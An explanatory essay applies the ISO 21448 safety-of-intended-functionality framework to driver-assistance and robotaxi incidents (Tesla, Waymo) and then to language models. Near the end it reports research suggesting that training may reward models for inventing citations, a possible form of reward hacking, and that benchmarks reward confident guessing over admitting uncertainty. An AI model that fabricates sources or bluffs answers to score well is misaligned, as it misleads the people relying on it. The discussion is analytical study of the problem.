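Raising the threshold for flagging an error reduces false alarms but misses more real errors. Uber made a similar trade-off when it delayed hard braking in its test cars to avoid reacting to false alarms. Developers can tolerate more false alarms if the response is mild, so the choice of threshold depends on how the car responds to an alarm.

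### After the alarm

ISO calls the response a fallback. A person takes over, the system continues driving, or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. ISO compares this condition to the safe state that functional safety engineers use after a fault. The word "minimal" matters because a car in traffic may have no completely safe state.

Slowing down is the mildest response. Halving the speed cuts braking distance to a quarter and gives the sensors more time, so slowing can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. The main danger is traffic behind. Some evidence suggests that unnecessary slowing often does little harm. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US regulator NHTSA closed the investigation on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This does not mean that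 sudden full braking, as in SMIRK, is equally harmless.

Stopping protects the people ahead of a car but makes the car an obstacle to the traffic behind it. A driver approaching at 120 km/h on a motorway covers 33 metres every second. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that had come to a complete stop on freeways before the crashes. Stopping in a traffic lane was dangerous, whatever the cause.

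A stopped car can also endanger people outside its path. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to keep driverless cars out of the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. Pulling over clears the lane, but to do so safely the car must detect what is around and underneath it, as the Cruise crash in San Francisco showed.

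Handing control to the driver avoids relying on the software that has just raised the alarm. But as in the low-sun example, the handover takes time, and the driver has to cope with the same conditions that impaired the camera.

### Misuse and the human supervisor

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch errors without waiting for an alarm, but some drivers will not. ISO 21448 distinguishes foreseeable misuse that can cause hazardous behaviour from foreseeable misuse that makes the consequences of such behaviour worse.

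Direct misuse can make the system behave dangerously. If a driver activates a motorway function in a city, for example, the car may drive past a stop sign. ISO treats the driver's action as a potential triggering condition because it helps cause the error. Indirect misuse doesn't change the system's behaviour but makes harm more likely or more severe. A Level 2 driver who falls asleep can't correct a mistake, and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt may suffer worse injuries.

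Harm after indirect misuse typically involves two functional insufficiencies. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is attentive. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and another prevents the camera from detecting that the driver has looked away. If the driver is attentive, or the camera detects the lapse in time, the driver may still correct the path.

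If $r$ is the rate of wrong paths, the rate at which nobody corrects them is roughly

$$r \times P(\text{inattentive}) \times P(\text{camera misses it} \mid \text{inattentive}).$$

If the system chooses one wrong path per 10,000 kilometres, the driver is inattentive 10 per cent of the time and the cabin camera misses 10 per cent of lapses, a wrong path will coincide with an undetected lapse about once in a million kilometres. This assumes that the three factors are independent, but they may be related. For example, low sun can dazzle the road camera and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses, which may hide the driver's eyes from the cabin camera. If the cabin camera then misses half of all lapses, the rate in those conditions rises to once in 200,000 kilometres, even if the sun causes no additional wrong paths.

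Better driving software can also make drivers less attentive, as the NTSB noted after the Tempe crash. If wrong paths became ten times rarer but drivers were inattentive 50 per cent of the time instead of 10, the rate at which the two coincided would only halve.

Attention is also difficult to measure. Some systems check for hands on the wheel, while others, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, use infrared cameras to track the driver's eyes. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Fortune (2022) that research has repeatedly found "people can look engaged and not be engaged". A driver may face the road with both hands on the wheel and still fail to understand what is happening.

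### Tesla's Autopilot

The largest body of public evidence on such failures comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

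For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and for less than two seconds in only eight. A car at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres in five seconds, and a driver who reacts within one second and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop it in about 90 metres.

In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with suitable data, drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet they had met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement at the time. This closely fits ISO's pattern, since Autopilot failed to respond to the hazard and the attention checks failed to keep the driver ready to step in.

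The figures do not show how often drivers supervise Autopilot well. The investigators looked at crashes, so drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time are missing from the data. Tesla also did not know about every crash, because its cars generally sent crash data only when an airbag or similar device deployed. NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

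Part of the problem was how Autopilot shared control with the driver. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot's automatic steering switched off, whereas the competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. In 55 crashes, drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it while the cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of these crashes happened within five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had a high degree of control over the car but weak safeguards on its use, and that this combination encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

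Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's inadequate checks on driver attention. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), almost 99 per cent had received the update by January 2026. The recall left drivers to manage the limits of Autopilot's perception.

It is unclear how well the update works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) says that the agency opened a new inquiry after 20 crashes involving updated cars, and that owners must opt in to part of the remedy and can easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, in tests with the camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The inquiry appears to still be open.

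### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also requires constant supervision, has such a runtime monitor. Tesla developed this "degradation detection system" when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021. The monitor is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. Without radar, the system can no longer check the cameras against a sensor that is less affected by these conditions.

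NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes and later identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the impaired visibility, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. A warning that late left the driver little chance to compensate for the misperception. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

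Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so nine is probably a minimum.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the step that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It focuses on whether FSD can detect the degradation and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). It appears to be ongoing, with no recall so far.

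In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the monitor's thresholds and its numbers of true and false alarms. The agency also asks about the trade-offs Tesla made when it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, such as whether the system then missed more real hazards. Another question is about the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla turned from red to yellow and stripped of its chime in 2024, making false alarms less annoying but real ones easier to overlook.

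The letter also asks whether Tesla's publicity has encouraged misuse. One example is a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". When a user asked about texting while using FSD, Musk answered "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla's website says drivers must supervise the system, but the company can hardly call texting at the wheel unforeseeable when its chief executive has publicly approved of it in some traffic.

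### Other investigations

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, into reports that FSD ran red lights and drove the wrong way (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). In December, NHTSA asked Tesla about FSD's ability to detect and respond to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). NHTSA has closed another case, on a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely. *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026) reports that the incidents all happened at low speed and that the agency considered Tesla's software changes sufficient.

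Like Tesla, comma.ai is under investigation. In September 2026 NHTSA opened a case on the company's driver-assistance software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

A report that a system was "engaged" in a crash does not by itself show that the system misread the road or that the driver failed to supervise it. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found three further cases in federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. In a fatal crash in Texas, investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

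## What happens when a hazard is found after release

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to set up a monitoring process before releasing a function and to run it while customers use the function. The argument for releasing the function depends on assumptions about traffic, weather and drivers, some of which may be wrong or stop being true.

Manufacturers watch for crashes, near misses, complaints and cases where a driver or remote operator had to step in. They also watch how people use the function, since a form of misuse may be more common than the developers expected. And they track changes on the road, such as new traffic rules or new kinds of vehicle.

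When engineers find a problem, they ask whether it reveals a new hazard or triggering condition, and whether the risk still meets the acceptance criterion. If it does not, they can change the software, narrow the operational design domain or switch the function off. If the risk is urgent, they should restrict the function first. They then repeat the pre-release analysis for the scenario, now treating it as known and hazardous.

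If a car does not recognise a work zone, nothing prompts it to record that it drove into one, so the manufacturer has to find out from remote staff, passengers or the police, or by comparing the car's route with records of road closures.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, went through this process several times in 2026. The main public record of events in the first half of the year is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in. On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned freeway work zone, and five more such entries followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

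On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes.

Waymo's Safety Board considered the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it could install the new software itself without sending cars to a dealer. It did so between 16 and 29 June, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

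The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in work zones. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo reported eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The three on 9 November came after another software update, which Waymo made on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

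California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two events behind the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The DMV told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that these events followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the entries in May.

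Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued to carry passengers on city streets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and by 30 November Waymo had no remedy except to keep the cars off freeways. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

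The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

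### Did the June remedy work?

Of the 24 entries in Waymo's two freeway recalls, 18 appear to date from just four days, which casts doubt on Waymo's description of the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers who misread a row of cones usually do so independently of each other.

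It is hard to tell whether the June update made entries rarer. Waymo listed 13 entries over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. The fleet grew in between, but a proper comparison would need the freeway kilometres driven and closures passed in each period, which Waymo did not give in its June filing. The update may have reduced the rate substantially, but it clearly did not remove the hazard.

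In the spring, Waymo reviewed the events, restricted the function, changed it and then lifted the restriction, which is the order ISO 21448 envisages. The weak point was the evidence for lifting the restriction. Waymo had known about the scenario since April, so it could test the new software on closures before letting the cars return. Either those tests did not closely enough resemble the closures the cars encountered in October, or Waymo accepted a remaining rate of entry into closures that the DMV later found intolerable.

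The school-bus recall of December 2025 was similar. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. A software recall can reach every car within days, but the percentage of cars updated doesn't measure whether the new version behaves safely.

### Perception, planning or specification

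Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's form, both in the first version, submitted on 17 June, and in the amended version of 2 July. In its description of the defect, Waymo explained that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone.

Failing to recognise a work zone is a misperception, or in ISO's terms a performance insufficiency. That description best fits what happened in Phoenix, where Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. But those closures were planned in advance, so the cars could have received them as data. Relying on the signs alone would be a gap in the specification, and Waymo's later changes to its procedures suggest that it saw room for improvement there.

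Giving priority to the wrong hazard is a planning error. A car may detect the cones correctly and still drive between them because its planner ranks something else on the freeway as more dangerous. This is an insufficiency of specification if engineers wrote that order of priorities, but closer to a performance insufficiency if the planner learned it from examples. Waymo's description does not make clear which it was.

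The November filing does not seem to separate the two explanations either. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the phrase to the DMV but links to the recall document.

Other Waymo recalls show more clearly that better perception would not be enough. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might enter flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting water that it might not be able to cross. NHTSA recorded tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

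In the school-bus problem, too, the cars first reacted correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early. Waymo also mentions in the report features that keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles. This suggests that stopping for the bus may have conflicted with keeping out of the way, although the cars may also have misjudged whether the bus had finished its stop.

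None of these descriptions mentions a broken part. Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the vehicles in the June recall had the defect, as one would expect of a weakness in shared software.

### Is a good average enough?

Waymo responds to its critics by citing its overall record, saying its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that this figure comes from more than 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million kilometres) through June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But injury crashes are common enough over such a distance that chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

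The figure for the reduction in injury crashes can be correct without measuring how safely the cars handle closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the entries into closed lanes in its November freeway recall, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. Even deaths would barely change the figure. If comparable drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, two further crashes that each killed a road worker would lower the reduction from 82 to 81.8 per cent.

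ISO 21448 therefore sets two conditions. The overall risk must be low enough, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. With $p_i$ again standing for how often a car meets scenario $i$, and $h_i$ for the probability of harm when it does, the conditions are roughly

$$\sum_i p_i\,h_i \leq R_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_i\,h_{i,g} \leq r_g \;\text{ for every known } i \text{ and every group } g.$$

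Here $h_{i,g}$ is the probability of harm to group $g$, such as road workers, and $r_g$ is the highest risk it is reasonable to impose on that group in one scenario. A fleet can easily meet the first condition and still fail the second. Whether Waymo failed it depends on the value of $r_g$, which the standard does not specify. The DMV in effect judged the risk too high when it called the entries an "imminent hazard to public safety".

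Koopman and Widen defend a position close to the second condition. They call the usual alternative "positive risk balance", meaning that a vehicle causes less harm overall than human drivers would, and note that both Waymo and Cruise have made it their main public argument. They consider it insufficient on its own, partly because of risk transfer, where a technology makes some people safer by putting others in more danger. Waymo's passengers might get a safer ride while road workers, who gain nothing from it, face cars that drive into coned-off areas. Another reason is negligence, since years of careful driving do not excuse a driver who breaks a traffic rule and injures someone.

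Some risks never appear in crash statistics. San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody has shown that any of them injured anyone, but people can die when a fire engine arrives late. The burden was unevenly spread, with eleven of the incidents in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls.

Koopman and Widen conclude that the definition of safety should change. They would call a system safe only if it meets all its safety constraints, meaning the limits that the people affected, regulators and others place on its risk or behaviour. Both ISO standards instead define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under the proposed definition, a low total risk would be one constraint. Others could include obeying an officer and staying out of closed lanes, and good performance on one constraint would not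 make up for breaking another. They also define loss to include more than injury, so blocking a fire engine would count.

A drawback of this definition is that somebody has to decide which constraints are legitimate and what to do when they conflict. If every stakeholder could add an absolute limit, no vehicle would count as safe, including those people drive now. Koopman and Widen leave open how to turn their engineering terms into law.

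There is also a serious case for judging by total harm. When a safer robotaxi does not make a trip, someone may make it in a more dangerous car. In the example above, Waymo's cars avoided 820 injury crashes. Those crashes would have happened if a regulator had kept the cars off the road until every known hazard was gone. The victims would have been as real as an injured road worker, though nobody could have named them. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this argument with simulations in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they examined, allowing automated cars once they were slightly better than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

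Total harm is hard to calculate because it depends partly on how people would otherwise travel. Koopman and Widen point out that buses and trains are much safer than cars, so robotaxis could increase injuries by attracting passengers away from public transport, even if they drive better than people do.

The total-harm argument is a strong reason not to remove robotaxis from the road altogether, but a much weaker reason to tolerate a particular hazard that the operator can avoid. Waymo stopped freeway rides but continued in the cities, which removed the danger to freeway workers and kept much of the safety benefit measured by its overall average. Someone who accepts the total-harm argument could still object that some passengers will now take human-driven cars on the freeway and be less safe. To support that objection, Waymo would have to show how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways,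 because a single figure for all its driving does not separate freeway trips from city trips.

### Recalls, liability and incident reports

As in the Cruise case, US recall law did not require a malfunction, and it applied to the closed-lane entries even without a crash or an injury. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA typically looks for a specific behaviour or design problem behind a pattern of incidents, and has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall risk balance. A company therefore cannot defend a dangerous behaviour by showing that its vehicles are safe on average. Koopman and Widen's examples include the recall of a driving system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) per hour.

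The recall system depends heavily on what the company discovers and reports. Developers of automated cars must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and one such report led to the investigation in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). This requirement does not cover a car that enters an empty closed lane without crashing.

The legal consequences also fit car sales better than robotaxi services. Once a manufacturer reports a safety defect, federal law forbids it from selling the affected equipment until it applies the remedy, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in a letter about an earlier recall. Waymo keeps its cars and sells rides, so a ban on sales does little to protect the public. The California DMV could act more directly through Waymo's permit, and it restricted freeway driving two days after the last three entries, eight days before Waymo filed the recall.

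European product liability law compensates people for damage rather than preventing it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to show that a part malfunctioned or that the manufacturer was careless.

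If a car like Waymo's entered a closed lane in the EU and injured a worker, the worker would have a good claim. People are entitled to expect that a car will stay out of a lane closed with cones, and a court must take any earlier recall into account. In most member states, the manufacturer could raise the "development risk" defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This would be very hard to establish after a recall for the same behaviour. But if the car caused no harm or damage, there would be no claim.

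The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition includes incidents as well as malfunctions, it covers a system that misreads a scene while every part is working. It does not cover near misses, because one of the listed outcomes must occur.

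| | Closed-lane entry with no harm | Entry that seriously injures a worker |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recall | Covered, if the behaviour poses an unreasonable risk | Covered on the same condition |
| EU product liability | Not covered | Covered, if the car lacked the safety people can expect |
| "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act | Does not meet the definition | Meets the definition, but the reporting duty does not apply directly to cars |

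The last entry in the table follows from how the EU divides its rules. Cars fall under separate type-approval law, which bars manufacturers from selling a vehicle until authorities approve it. Most of the AI Act's obligations, including the duty to report serious incidents, do not apply to AI systems that are safety components of such vehicles. Under the Act, the European Commission must instead take the technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. To learn that an automated vehicle had entered a closed lane, a European authority would have to rely on type-approval law's own reporting duties for such vehicles.

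## Applying the framework to language models

ISO wrote its standard for road vehicles, but most of its definitions do not depend on a vehicle's hardware. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can also misread a situation even when every part works as designed.

Suppose a hospital uses a language-model assistant to calculate children's doses. A six-year-old's record gives the weight as "44", without a unit. The nurse weighed the child in pounds, so the child weighs 20 kilograms, but the assistant takes the number as kilograms. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, it recommends 440 milligrams instead of 200, which is 2.2 times the correct dose. The software ran as written, the model copied the number correctly, and the multiplication is right. The child comes to harm only if someone acts on the answer.

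| ISO 21448 | For a language model | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | A situation for which nobody specified the right response | No rule for a weight without a unit |
| Performance insufficiency | A limit of the model's knowledge, reasoning or speed | The model does not notice that 44 kilograms is implausible at age six |
| Triggering condition | A feature of the input that activates the insufficiency | A weight in pounds with no unit |
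| Output insufficiency | A wrong result from one element | "44 kg" goes into the calculation |
| Hazardous behaviour | An answer or action of the whole application that can lead to a hazard | It recommends 440 milligrams without a warning |
| Hazardous event | The hazard meets circumstances in which it can cause harm | A nurse prepares the dose |
| Operational design domain | The tasks, users and inputs that the specification covers | Children's doses, for hospital staff, from weights in kilograms |
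| Acceptance criterion | The tolerable rate of harm | For example, one harmful overdose in 10 million calculations |

Researchers have published little on applying the framework to language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model's slow responses as a limitation covered by ISO 21448. The other entries in the table are proposals without a published source.

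The two insufficiencies call for different changes. To close the gap in the specification, the developers could make the assistant ask whenever a unit is missing. If one in 20 of the weights without a unit is in pounds, the assistant would ask 20 questions for every wrong dose it prevented, and busy staff might start answering "kilograms" without checking. A form that requires a unit with every weight would avoid these questions for new records, but it would not add the missing units to old ones.

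To compensate for the model's weakness, ordinary code could compare each weight with the normal range for the patient's age. This would catch 44 kilograms at age six, but it might not catch the error for an adult whose record says "154", because some adults do weigh 154 kilograms. The developers could also train the model to spot implausible weights. This would help in more situations, but they could not show that it always works. Finally, the assistant could display "based on 44 kg" beside the dose, which would rely on the nurse to notice the error, as a Level 2 car relies on its driver.

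Variants of the case fall into all four scenario areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the record says "44 lb", and tests show that the assistant converts it | Area 2: the record says "44", and the developers know that the assistant assumes kilograms |
| Unknown | Area 4: the record gives the weight in stones, which nobody tested, and the assistant converts it | Area 3: a long record also contains the mother's weight, which nobody tested, and the assistant uses it |

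One correct answer is not enough to place a case in area 1, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An assistant that asks for the unit in 95 of 100 runs on the same record still gives a wrong dose in the other five.

### False statements without a malfunction

The input in the dose example is ambiguous, but language models also make false statements in fluent, confident prose when the question is clear. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, gave the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They trace hallucinations to ordinary statistical error in training and to tests that reward guessing.

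A model's first stage of training, called pretraining, fits its probabilities to a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. They assume training text without any errors and use the model's own probabilities as the judge, so that an answer counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

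$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the rate at which it misjudges answers drawn from an even mixture of valid and wrong ones. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and wrong answers. $\delta$ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

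For spelling, the model can distinguish valid from invalid text, so the bound is close to zero. A person's birthday follows no pattern. If it is missing from the training text, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so a calibrated model that gives a date will usually give a wrong one.

To estimate how many such facts are missing, the researchers use the share of training facts that appear exactly once, following the same reasoning as Good-Turing estimation. If $N$ is the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$ is this share, then with at least 99 per cent probability

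$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a calibrated model should therefore get roughly 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. With a billion examples, the exact guarantee is about 19 per cent. With a million, it is only about 8 per cent. In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that hallucination rises roughly in line with the share of facts seen once.

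Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right improves the expected score. The researchers propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, guessing then pays only when

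$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t.$$

For a dose assistant that should answer only when it is more than 99 per cent likely to be right, the penalty for a wrong answer would be 99 points.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on four models with 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer twice and withhold its answer if the two responses disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from their reported scores.

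| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The change removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that competes on accuracy would reject it. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer errors, but companies still have this incentive wherever tests count only correct answers.

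In ISO's terms, missing knowledge is a performance insufficiency. The reward for guessing is closer to an insufficiency of specification, because developers who select models by accuracy have in effect specified the wrong aim. Neither insufficiency requires a bug. Kalai and colleagues' theory does not cover the dose example, because it excludes errors that depend on "latent context", meaning facts outside the prompt and the response, such as the unit on the scale. ISO's concept is broader here because it covers anything in the surroundings that makes the output dangerous.

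### Objections to the explanation

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that incentives cannot solve the problem. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must always produce a next word. They say it cannot detect when it has no basis for that word, and that "I don't know" is just another pattern of text. In their experiments, an external program prevented all false answers by checking each claim against a structured store of facts and blocking those that failed.

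But a learned pattern can still be useful if it appears at the right moments. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues repeated questions that two small open models had answered wrongly, varying the wording and settings. When the instructions did not mention uncertainty, the models stayed confidently wrong throughout on 36 per cent of these questions. When one of the instructions invited them to say "I don't know", that figure fell to 4 per cent, and the share on which they expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 per cent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers, with little loss of performance in larger models. Neither method removes every error, and the external checker can do so only where somebody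 has compiled the facts.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, at least one rewording or change of settings produced the right answer on 62 per cent of the questions, which suggests that many errors do not come from missing knowledge. This figure may be too high, because lucky guesses also count. A model that picks at random among 20 plausible answers has a 40 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Even so, developers should try rewording a question before they conclude that the model lacks the fact.

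Critics also question the theory's mathematical assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala (2024), has no notion of truth beyond what the source of the training documents could contain. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, add that this version treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where known compounds make some unknown ones more plausible. Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that models correctly predicted more new materials and DNA changes when trained on data with more facts that appeared only once. Removing rare facts from the training data to reduce hallucination could therefore make a model less useful.

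Academic references are the hardest case for the theory. Most publications are mentioned many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet language models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store titles.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8 per cent in versions that had only been pretrained and 56.7 per cent in those trained further. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained versions than in the pretrained-only ones. These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But the increase was not concentrated on the questions Naboulsi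 had predicted, and a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request. Naboulsi's answer to whether reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven".

Even if better scoring works, companies may not want it. Wei Xing argues in ScienceAlert that users want confident answers to every question and that estimating uncertainty takes more computation than guessing. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) also notes that a model that abstains still fails at its task, because its picture of the world remains incomplete. If a medical assistant refuses to calculate a child's dose, for example, the child may wait longer for treatment.

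### What triggers errors

False premises are among the best-documented triggering conditions. For example, a user might ask for the usual dose of a drug that does not exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports a test of a language model that runs on users' own devices. Given 110 questions with a false premise, the model confidently made up an answer to 69.1 per cent. It was rarely too cautious, refusing only 0.7 per cent of 150 answerable questions.

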